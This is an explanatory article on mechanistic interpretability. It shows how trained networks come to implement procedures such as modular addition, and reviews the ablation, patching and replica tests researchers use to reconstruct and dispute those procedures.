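# Reconstructing the algorithms that AI systems devise for themselves

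## How a machine can acquire a procedure nobody wrote

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers. Engineers write the program, but a training process sets the numbers, adjusting them gradually until the program's outputs on a collection of examples are close to the ones its makers want. Chatbots, image classifiers and many game-playing systems work this way. After training, a network may add, translate or plan through a definite series of steps that no engineer chose or needs to know. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the steps from a network's internal parts, and check their answers by interfering with those parts.

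The code that people write can be very short. Karpathy's *microgpt*, a project of February 2026, contains everything needed to train and run a small GPT, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, in 200 lines of plain Python. He says larger versions add only efficiency. None of the 200 lines is a rule of grammar. In ordinary software, a programmer writes source code and a compiler turns it into the binary file that the machine runs, so the source once existed even if it has since been lost. Training goes directly from a goal to the network's numbers, and in the words of the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, "there was never anything like source code in the middle".

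### Turing's puzzle about rules that change

The last section of Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that proposed what people now call the Turing test, is about learning machines. His reason for considering them was partly practical. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish a program able to pass the test. To speed this up, he proposed writing a simple program, a "child machine", and educating it. He had already taught one such machine a few things using reward and punishment signals, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

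Education of this kind looks paradoxical. Turing asked, "How can the rules of operation of the machine change?" A complete set of rules would specify how the machine reacts after every possible history, including its lessons, so those rules never change. Turing accepted this, but answered that learning changes a less ambitious kind of rule, which has "only an ephemeral validity". He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States but did not develop it. Presumably the Constitution stays the same while the laws made under it change. The Constitution also contains a procedure for its own amendment, which is more like the case of agents that edit their own program.

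Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict what the machine will do. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. He also described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and thought there were probably very many satisfactory solutions. If so, a teacher who is satisfied with the machine's answers still does not know which solution it has found.

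Seeing more of a machine's answers may not settle which procedure it uses. Earlier in the paper, Turing described a program he had written for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number. The program had not learned its procedure, but it shows how little outside observation can reveal about even a small program. Someone studying a neural network has an advantage over Turing's challengers because they can also inspect the network's internals.

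### The parts of a network

A neuron in a neural network is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a stored number, adds up the products, usually adds one more stored number, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. A common function is ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The stored numbers are the network's parameters, or weights. A neuron's result for a particular input is its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs.

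Training usually proceeds by gradient descent. The parameters start at random values. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and calculus gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Each parameter then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the rule as

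θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

where θ stands for all the parameters, t counts the steps, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of those rates, and η sets the size of the step. The rule contains nothing about method. Any setting of the parameters that gives a low loss will do, whatever procedure it amounts to.

Two designs recur in the research on learned procedures. A recurrent network takes in a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of activations forward from each step to the next, using the same parameters at every step. A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a list of activations for each position in a text, where a position is a word or part of a word. Each layer adds to these lists through attention, which moves information between positions, and through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. Barez and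 colleagues point out that because the layers add to a list rather than replace it, its contents at any depth equal the starting values plus everything that earlier parts have added. This running total is called the residual stream, and it lets researchers ask what one part contributed.

### One line of code, several algorithms

How a change of numbers can amount to a change of algorithm is easiest to see in a network with one neuron:

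out = u·ReLU(x − y) + c·x + d·y

The inputs are x and y, and the parameters are u, c and d. When x = 3 and y = 5, the neuron receives −2 and so produces 0. With (u, c, d) set to (1, 0, 1), the output is 0 + 0 + 5 = 5. With (−1, 1, 0), it is 0 + 3 + 0 = 3. When the inputs are swapped, so that x = 5 and y = 3, the neuron produces 2. The first setting then gives 2 + 0 + 3 = 5, and the second gives −2 + 5 + 0 = 3.

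With (1, 0, 1), the line returns the larger number, and with (−1, 1, 0) the smaller. The neuron computes the amount by which x exceeds y, or zero if it doesn't. Adding that amount to y gives the maximum, and subtracting it from x gives the minimum. A third setting, (2, −1, 1), returns the distance between the two numbers. The line is the same in all three cases, and it limits what can be computed, since no choice of u, c and d will make it multiply x by y. This is a small example of Turing's answer, with the formula as the rule that never changes and the values of u, c and d as the ephemeral ones.

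Gradient descent can make the switch. If the network starts at the maximum setting and receives 3 and 5 with a target of 3, it returns 5, a squared error of 4. The error's rate of change is 12 for c, 20 for d and 0 for u, which has no effect because the neuron outputs 0 for this pair. With η = 0.01, c falls from 0 to −0.12 and d from 1 to 0.8, which lowers the output to 3.64. The output improves even though c moves away from its final value of 1, because the rule uses only the local slope. Over a good mixture of pairs, repeated small steps reach u = −1, c = 1, d = 0, the only setting of this network that gives no error on any pair; large networks have no such unique solution.

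The person who wrote x − y inside the ReLU had arguably already supplied half of the algorithm. In a real network, the numbers inside the ReLU are parameters too, so training also determines which quantities the neurons compare.

### Parameters, inference code and temporary state

Three different things can change in a system like this, and saying that a machine "reprograms itself" tends to conflate them. Olah's June 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, helps to distinguish them by comparing the parts of a network with the parts of a conventional computer.

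| | What it is | When it changes | In the example | Counterpart in a conventional computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The stored numbers | During training | u, c and d | The binary program |
| Inference code | The program that combines parameters and input | When a person or an agent rewrites it | The formula for "out" | The processor or interpreter that runs the binary |
| Temporary state | The activations | With every input | The neuron's 0 on (3, 5), or 2 on (5, 3) | The contents of memory during a run |

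In this comparison, the learned procedure is in the parameters, and the code that engineers wrote is more like the machine that runs it. So even if we know that a network's code has stayed the same, we know very little about whether its algorithm has changed.

The three kinds of change differ in what they leave to study. An agent that rewrites its inference code leaves text, which a programmer can compare with the earlier version line by line. Training leaves a new set of unlabeled parameter values. Temporary state disappears unless someone records it, which matters for networks that adapt to a new task only through their activations while their parameters stay fixed.

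Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can log every weight, activation and gradient, and they attribute the difficulty of understanding the system to its complexity, not its opacity. Olah argues for studying the parameters instead of simply trying more inputs, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of values in each, whereas the parameters, however many, are a finite description of what the network does with all of them. But a parameter means nothing alone. A program statement such as y = x + 5 is meaningless until one knows what x and y stand for, and likewise u = 1 means "add the excess" only because the neuron carries the excess of x over y.

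### Three questions about a learned procedure

*What is the procedure?* "It returns the larger number" describes behaviour and leaves the steps open. Here is another network that returns the larger number on every pair:

out = ½·ReLU(x − y) + ½·ReLU(y − x) + ½·x + ½·y

The second network takes the average of x and y and adds half the distance between them, whereas the one-neuron network adds to y any amount by which x exceeds it. Both produce the larger number, so no amount of testing from outside could tell them apart. To explain how a network works, we have to identify which properties its activations stand for and how one leads to another. Researchers call a pattern of activation that stands for one property a feature, and a connected set of parts that together carry out one computation a circuit. A reconstruction is a human-readable account of the whole procedure, tested against the network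 itself.

Suppose that the one-neuron network starts from the maximum setting and has to learn the minimum, but y is the larger number in every training pair. The neuron always outputs 0, so training never changes u from 1. Training moves c to 1 and d to 0, then stops because the network now returns x, which is correct for every training pair. Given 5 and 3, however, the network returns 2 + 5 = 7 instead of 3. The finished parameters don't show that u = 1 is left over from the starting setting. To find that out, a researcher needs the training data and copies of the network saved during training.

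One test of an account is whether it predicts behaviour not yet seen. Someone who had seen only that network's answers in training would conclude that it finds the minimum and expect 3, while someone who had read its parameters would predict 7 before running it. Barez and colleagues' measure is how much more often people correctly predict a network's behaviour on held-out inputs (inputs set aside until the test) with the explanation than without it. An account that fits every case used to devise it but does not improve predictions beyond them may be only a summary of those cases.

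### Ways of testing an explanation

Ablation removes a part of a network, usually by overwriting its activation with zero or an average value, and compares the behaviour before and after. Silencing the neuron in the one-neuron maximum network makes the output always y, so on 5 and 3 the answer falls from 5 to 3. Silencing the matching neuron, ReLU(x − y), in the averaging network lowers the answer on the same pair from 5 to 4. Ablation can therefore distinguish two networks that give the same output for every input. It can also mislead, because on 3 and 5 the neuron is already at zero and silencing it changes nothing. An experimenter who tried only such pairs would wrongly conclude that the neuron has no function. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring a part's necessity, which is the share of performance lost when it is removed, and its sufficiency, which is the share that remains when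 only that part works normally. Both scores need to be compared with those of random parts of the same size.

A further complication in large networks is that the measured effect of ablating a part mixes the part's importance with the response of everything downstream. When researchers ablate attention heads, the separate units that make up a transformer's attention, later parts of the network partly compensate, to a degree that varies with the input. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, yet permanent damage to the region causes only a passing deficit.

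Activation patching replaces an activation, whereas ablation removes it. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second answer changes to match the first. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) demonstrates this on a transformer that classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. The network answered "rain" in one run, but copying in the output of any one of the first three MLP blocks from a run on a vacuum cleaner changed the answer to "vacuum cleaner". This locates information that can decide the answer, but does not show what those blocks compute.

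Hu and colleagues separate three easily confused claims: that information is present in an activation, that the network uses it, and that the part holding it plays a particular role. A researcher may be able to read a property from the activations even if nothing downstream depends on it. Patching and ablation can show that a part matters, but establishing its role takes an experiment for which rival accounts imply different results. For example, the neuron in the maximum network might be a switch whose positive values mean "return x", or it might carry an excess that the network adds to y. When x is 5 and y is 3, the neuron produces 2, which a researcher can copy into a run where x is 1 and y is 3. If the neuron is a switch, the output should be x, which is 1. If it carries an excess, the output should be 2 + 3 = 5, and the network does output 5.

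Patching and removal can also give different but correct measurements of the same part's importance. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, compares patching, which alters one run, with edits to the weights, which alter every run. In an idealised model where the parts simply add their contributions, patching moves the output in proportion to the difference between a part's activations in the two runs, while deleting the part moves it in proportion to the activation's level in the run under study. Neither quantity sets a limit on the other. For example, a network might have two neurons that back each other up, each producing 2 on a yes-input and 0 on a no-input, and answer yes when their sum exceeds 1. Copying either neuron's 2 into the no-run flips the answer to yes, which makes that neuron look decisive, but deleting either one changes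 no answers, which makes it look dispensable.

For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends accepting a proposed circuit only after several tests. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to held-out examples. The text also warns that a copied activation may be incompatible with the activations around it, leaving the network in a state that no real input would produce.

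The most demanding form of replacement is a replica built by hand. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves. They worked out from the weights how the network assembles curves from lines and edges. To test their explanation, they wrote a small Python program that set the weights of a fresh network, with hundreds of neurons over five layers, without any training. When they showed both networks synthetic curves of many radii and orientations, the artificial neurons responded much as the natural ones did. This test is stronger than comparing final answers because it also compares activations inside the networks, which could reveal that a replica reaches the same result by another route. The replica did not cope well with colour and texture, so the recovered algorithm explains how the natural neurons detect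 the shape of a curve, but not whatever else they do to find curves in coloured, textured photographs.

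## Modular addition: a learned algorithm recovered in full

A meeting that starts at 10 o'clock and lasts three hours ends at 1, because the numbers on a clock start again after 12. Mathematicians call this modular addition, and 12 is the modulus. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add with a modulus of 113, so 60 + 70 gives 130 − 113 = 17. They then worked out from the parameters how the networks did it.

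The researchers' main network has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. It takes three symbols as input, the two numbers and an equals sign, and outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Each number has its own symbol, so the input doesn't show that 61 comes after 60. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It memorised the training pairs early and succeeded on the others only much later, a delay known as grokking. Memorised sums can't explain that later success, so the network must have some procedure for pairs it had never seen.

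### Addition as rotation

The network's first set of parameters gives each number a list of 128 values, its embedding. Nanda and colleagues found that the embeddings arrange the numbers around circles. On a circle of frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so the numbers wind around the circle k times between 0 and 113. The network relies on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and performs the same steps at each.

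1. It represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

Each candidate's score is a weighted sum of the five results. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. When c is the right answer, this happens at every frequency. Wrapping needs no extra step because moving 113 places around the circle always makes a whole number of turns, so 130 and 17 land on the same point.

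The meeting at 10 o'clock shows how this works. With a modulus of 12 and a frequency of 1, each number sits 30° further around the circle than the last, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.866 and 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866 and a sine of (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1. Candidate 1 scores 0.866² + 0.5² = 1, and candidate 2 scores 0.866 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.866 = 0.866.

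The right answer scores highest, but only by 0.134. With 113 numbers, the lead would shrink to about 0.0015, whichever single frequency the network used. Adding a second frequency makes the lead much larger. At frequency 5 on the 12-hour clock, the sum and candidate 1 are both at 150° and candidate 2 is at 300°, so candidate 2 scores −0.866 and its total falls to 0. The right answer now totals 2, and the next-highest candidates, 3 and 11, total 1 each.

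The same thing happens in the real network. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 almost coincide, because 14 × 8 = 112, one less than 113. For 60 + 70, the wrong answer 25 therefore scores 0.998 at that frequency, against 1 for the right answer, 17. But Nanda and colleagues point out that frequency 35 gives a difference of 8 a score of −0.990. A difference of 16 scores well at both of those frequencies, but frequency 52 lowers its total.

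The identities require multiplication, which is awkward for ReLU neurons. Attention can help, because an attention head multiplies the information it moves by a weight, and here both depend on the input numbers. In the main network, two of the four heads each appear to form products of waves at a single frequency. The other two seem only to make the embeddings larger.

### The evidence for the reconstruction

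The output map, the set of parameters that turns neuron activations into scores, could respond to as many as 113 independent patterns of activity. Nanda and colleagues found that it has a rank of about 10, meaning that it responds to about ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Subtracting those ten leaves less than 0.55% of the map's size. The neurons' measured activity along the ten patterns matched the cosines and sines of the summed angles, with a fit of between 93% and 98%.

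The final scores provide a further test of the reconstructed algorithm. The model gives one score to each candidate answer for each pair of inputs, more than 1.4 million in all. A formula with five adjustable numbers, one for the strength of each wave, accounts for 95% of the variance in these scores.

Ablations then showed that the network's answers depend on the waves. Removing the five key frequencies from the scores reduced the network's performance to chance. Removing everything else lowered the loss on test pairs by 70%, though the loss was already so close to zero (0.00000024) that the gain has no practical importance. The gain does suggest that the discarded part contained no other piece of the method, since removing such a piece should have done harm. The team also replaced the activations of 433 neurons with the formulas they had fitted to them, and accuracy did not change.

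Four more networks, which differed from the main one only in their random starting values, used the same algorithm with different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Finding a network's frequencies therefore requires examining that particular network.

Even here, "in full" needs some qualification. The formulas fit the other 79 neurons less well, and 5% of the variance in the scores remains unexplained. The account is also more detailed about which waves the neurons carry than about how neurons with a ReLU produce them, and later work disputed its explanation of how they do so.

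### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the rotation algorithm Clock and found networks that seemed to do something else. They compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59, an ordinary one and one whose attention they fixed at a constant value so that it could no longer multiply. Both learned to add perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles.

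In the method called Pizza, the network takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions. On the 12-hour clock, 10 is at (0.5, −0.866) and 3 is at (0, 1), so the midpoint is (0.25, 0.067), at an angle of 15°. Doubling the angle gives 30°, the position of 1. The midpoint of 11 and 2, which also add up to 1, lies in the same direction but further from the centre. Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

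The network can find the slice without multiplying one input by the other. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and a network can compute each absolute value with two ReLUs, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Unlike Clock, Pizza can't distinguish between sums when the two numbers sit on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. On a clock face, 10 + 4 gives 2 and 9 + 3 gives 0, but both pairs have the same midpoint. In general, the Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which approaches zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides. With an odd modulus like 59, no pair is exactly opposite, but many come close. The networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one are not nearly opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the constant-attention network,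 its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%. The ordinary transformer reached 100% with three.

The extra factor makes the two accounts testable. In the constant-attention network, the score of the right answer depended heavily on a − b, as Pizza predicts. When the researchers isolated the circles one at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the network's scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. They also trained many networks with attention set at different levels between constant and normal. Networks closer to constant attention mostly learned Pizza and those closer to normal mostly learned Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary. In wider networks, attention had to be closer to normal before Clock became the more common result. Some networks seemed to mix the two.

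Many of the networks fit neither description, a result that has received less notice. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers passed their strict test for circular embeddings, as did only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest had arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the team left for others to analyse. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), however, calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity and cites seven studies that report it.

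### Are they the same algorithm after all?

Two papers from an overlapping group of researchers have argued that these algorithms differ less than they seem to. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had released. They grouped the MLP neurons by frequency and examined the totals entering each group before the ReLU. A true Clock would place every pair of input numbers on the rim of a circle there. In both networks, the pairs instead filled a disc, as they would if the network added two positions on a circle, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation. Both networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together on the circle, a pattern supposedly characteristic of Pizza.

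They conclude that both designs implement one algorithm and that Clock, though possible in theory, doesn't arise naturally. If the neurons' inputs contain only a wave in a plus a wave in b, most of the multiplying must happen in the ReLU, not in attention. Their evidence about the neurons' inputs is good, but perhaps not enough to show that the whole algorithm is the same. Two networks can share an intermediate step but process it differently afterwards, and Zhong's team had found their clearest difference in the final scores.

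In the earlier paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) look for common ground at a more abstract level. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. So one can add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then combining the two remainders.

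A prime such as 113 has no factors to use in this way, but McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with approximate clues. In the earlier example, 60 + 70, the answer is 17. At frequency 14 the nearest neighbours of 17 are 9 and 25, followed by 1 and 33, so neurons tuned to that frequency narrow the answer down to a group like 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33. At frequency 35 the group is 46, 88, 17, 59 and 101, and only 17 appears in both.

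The team proved that, under this account, a set of randomly chosen frequencies will probably give the right answer a clear lead if its size is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. As predicted, the number of frequencies grew logarithmically when they trained Clock-type, Pizza-type and plain MLP networks on moduli of very different sizes. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that divide it and so give exact clues.

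The exception is MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which use every available frequency. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer or trainable embeddings changes this. They leave open the possibility that the networks are doing something everyone has missed.

Whether Clock and Pizza count as one algorithm depends partly on how much detail the word "algorithm" is meant to cover. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but keep their lists in different data structures. Their template is the better description for predicting how many frequencies a new network will use, but it does not show which pairs are hard for a particular network.

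### Rearrangements and a dispute over the same networks

Modular addition, like turning a clock hand, is an example of what mathematicians call a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) examines whether the rotation algorithm extends to other groups, mainly the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The task is to find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as two in succession, and the order of the two matters.

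The proposal uses representations, which assign a matrix (a square table of numbers) to each operation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two operations. For turns of a clock, the matrices are 2 × 2 tables of cosines and sines, and multiplying them gives the same trigonometric identities that the addition network uses. In the general algorithm, a network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. For each candidate answer, it then multiplies the result by the inverse of the candidate's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries, which gives the largest sum for the right answer.

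In the main network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and removing both from the scores made performance worse than chance. Both the choice and the number of representations varied across 50 networks with different random starts. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that all the networks' solutions come from one family, but which members of that family a given network learns is somewhat arbitrary.

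Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in a trivial case where the matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They instead saw neurons that track membership in certain sets, called cosets, such as all the rearrangements that send object 1 to place 5. Each of these neurons receives one contribution from each input, and the two cancel when the combined rearrangement belongs to the set. Knowing membership in 25 such sets is enough to identify any of the 120 rearrangements.

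On this view, the representations still show up in the data, but as a side effect, because a function that depends only on these sets tends to line up with particular representations. To decide between the accounts, Stander and colleagues replaced every ReLU with an absolute value. This should help a network that relies on cancellation, since a ReLU throws away half the cases where the contributions fail to cancel. The loss went down, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

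Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) offered a third explanation in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They argued that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. In their account, the representations shuffle a small set of learned vectors, which produces both patterns the earlier teams had seen.

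They tested the accounts by turning each into a proof. A program takes the network's parameters and the proposed explanation and calculates an accuracy that the network is certain to reach, preferably faster than by trying every pair. A wrong or incomplete explanation can only weaken this guarantee. Across 100 networks, Wu and colleagues' explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of them, in about a third of the time it takes to try every pair. The coset explanation guaranteed no accuracy above zero for any of them.

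For about half the networks, Wu and colleagues' own explanation also yielded no guarantee, and many of those networks turned out to have a structure that it does not describe. Wu and colleagues accept that a failed guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may just be clumsy. Their most worrying result came from repeating Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account cannot fit. The results came out in the same direction, so an explanation can pass a series of causal tests without being right.

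### Multiplication in the wrong basis

Small transformers can also learn modular multiplication, but for some time their method looked much messier than the one for addition. Earlier researchers had broken the embeddings down into waves and found every frequency in similar amounts. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained Nanda's design with the same settings on multiplication modulo 113, leaving out zero, and found that the method had looked messy because of the order in which people had listed the numbers.

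A smaller modulus shows why the order matters. With a modulus of 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which covers every number from 1 to 6. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, because 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents, which are called discrete logarithms. The same method works for a modulus of 113, also with powers of 3.

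When Nguyen arranged the numbers by exponent, the waves became simple, and four frequencies stood out where none had before. The Gini coefficient, which here is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a few dominate, rose from 0.07 to 0.58. The number of neurons with more than 85% of their energy at one frequency rose from 0 to 496 out of 512. Nguyen concludes that the network adds exponents the way the earlier networks add numbers. About 80% of the random starts he tried gave the same mechanism. He reports no ablations, so the evidence that the network uses these waves is less complete than it was for addition.

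Both breakdowns of the embeddings are exact, so a researcher could rebuild the parameters from either, but only one is short enough to understand. A network may therefore look unreadable because of the coordinates the researcher chose. Finding better coordinates here required knowledge of the task, and researchers may have no such hint for a task with no known mathematics behind it.

### Does a network have one correct explanation?

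Researchers had studied these networks for years and still disagreed about them, even though they fully understood the tasks and could test every input. Some of their accounts may be wrong, or the usual tests may allow more than one account to pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined the second possibility using networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations.

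In their first example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computes XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". The aim is to find which steps the network uses and where it computes them.

They followed the two strategies common in the field. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The team ran every possible subnetwork with all other parts removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates consistently with their activations, and found 536 per circuit on average, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

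In the second strategy, a researcher starts with an algorithm and searches for it in the network. The researcher changes an intermediate value in the algorithm and at the matching place in the network, then checks that the outputs still agree. The team tested only two candidate algorithms but found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpretation with the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did with the second.

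Some of this plurality is less alarming than it looks from the totals, because running a circuit by itself tests whether it is sufficient, not whether it is necessary. A network with redundant parts will contain many sufficient circuits. That objection does not apply to the second strategy, which intervenes on the whole network.

A broader reply is that a network's parameters define one calculation, which can be summarised in many ways. Describing a neuron as a logic gate keeps only the range its activation falls in and discards the exact strength, so it is unsurprising that many such descriptions fit. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter rules, under which an explanation must account for everything in the network and justify whatever it leaves out. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, since simplicity did not single out one candidate in their experiments.

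XOR is also a very simple task, with only four possible inputs. An account of the addition network has to match 1.4 million scores with five adjustable numbers, and far fewer rival accounts could do that. One of the team's own results supports this. When they trained networks to compute several logic functions at once, the number of explanations per network fell as they added functions, up to about four. But a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why it would. Nobody has made a comparable count for modular addition.

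Researchers could also accept several explanations and ask only that each be useful for prediction and control. This seems right when the explanations predict the same result for every experiment anyone might want to run. Physicists, for example, have long used two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities and predict the same motions. But Clock and Pizza make different predictions, which a researcher can test, about whether the score of the right answer drops when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle.

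## How a procedure forms during training

The final parameters of an addition network don't show when it came to rely on certain frequencies or why it uses those and not others. Copies saved during training can help, but only if researchers can detect a partly formed procedure in them. Nanda and colleagues derived a way to do this from their own reconstruction.

### Before the network groks

Their main network memorised its training pairs early, but its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data, each of which produced one update). Judging by accuracy alone, the network barely changed in between.

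Nanda's team examined that interval with two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly while the behaviour seems to jump. For both, the team broke the network's scores into waves and deleted some of them before computing the loss. Restricted loss keeps only the waves that the rotation algorithm produces at the finished network's five frequencies, so it measures how well that algorithm would do alone. Excluded loss, which the team computed on the training pairs, deletes only those five frequencies. Deleting them does little harm to a memorised solution, which should be spread over many frequencies, but it stops the rotation algorithm from working.

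| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network kept answering the training pairs correctly but came to rely on rotation to do so. Test accuracy jumped only during cleanup, presumably because the remnants of the memorised solution had been lowering accuracy on unseen pairs.

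Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common addition to the training rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. A parameter stays large only if the updates that reduce the loss keep counteracting this shrinkage. Rotation gives the right answers with smaller parameters than memorisation needs, so once both are present, weight decay favours rotation. The sum of the squared parameters fell during circuit formation and more steeply during cleanup. With less weight decay, the networks took much longer to grok, and with no weight decay or similar penalty, they did not grok. With enough training data, the delay disappeared and both losses fell together.

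Computing the two measures requires the five frequencies of the finished network, so Nanda and colleagues could not have used them to predict when the jump would come.

### From a record of every update to a reason

A complete record of this training run would be easy to keep. The network has more than 200,000 parameters and went through 40,000 updates, so the record would hold over 8 billion values. Anyone could use it to calculate exactly how the wave at frequency 14 grew, but it would not explain why this network settled on that frequency when other random starts led to different ones. Explaining that requires a rule that identifies the few starting values that mattered and predicts what would have happened if they had been different. Simon and colleagues make a similar point about theories of deep learning, comparing a theory that describes everything to a map the size of the world.

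*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives such a rule for a simpler network, which adds modulo 23 using a single hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons and no attention. Each neuron has 23 input weights, one for each number, and 23 output weights, one for each possible answer. The neuron adds its input weights for x and y, applies the ReLU, then multiplies the result by each output weight and adds the product to that answer's score.

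A neuron's input weights, plotted in order, look like noise at the start of training and like a single cosine wave at the end. Any 23 numbers can be written as the sum of a constant and 11 waves of different frequencies. Every neuron's input weights start with all 11 waves in random sizes, and by the end of training one wave dominates. The same frequency comes to dominate the neuron's output weights.

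Each wave also has a phase, the angle by which it is shifted sideways. In the trained network, the output phase ψ is twice the input phase φ. This makes sense for an adding machine, because x and y each bring the input shift along once, and the output wave has to match their combined shift. The misalignment D = 2φ − ψ measures how far a frequency is from this arrangement. For a neuron that squares its total instead of applying a ReLU, and whose parameters start very small, He and colleagues derive the growth of each frequency:

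dα/dt ≈ 2p·α·β·cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p·α²·cos D

Here α and β are the sizes of the input and output waves, and p is the modulus. A third equation describes how D moves towards zero.

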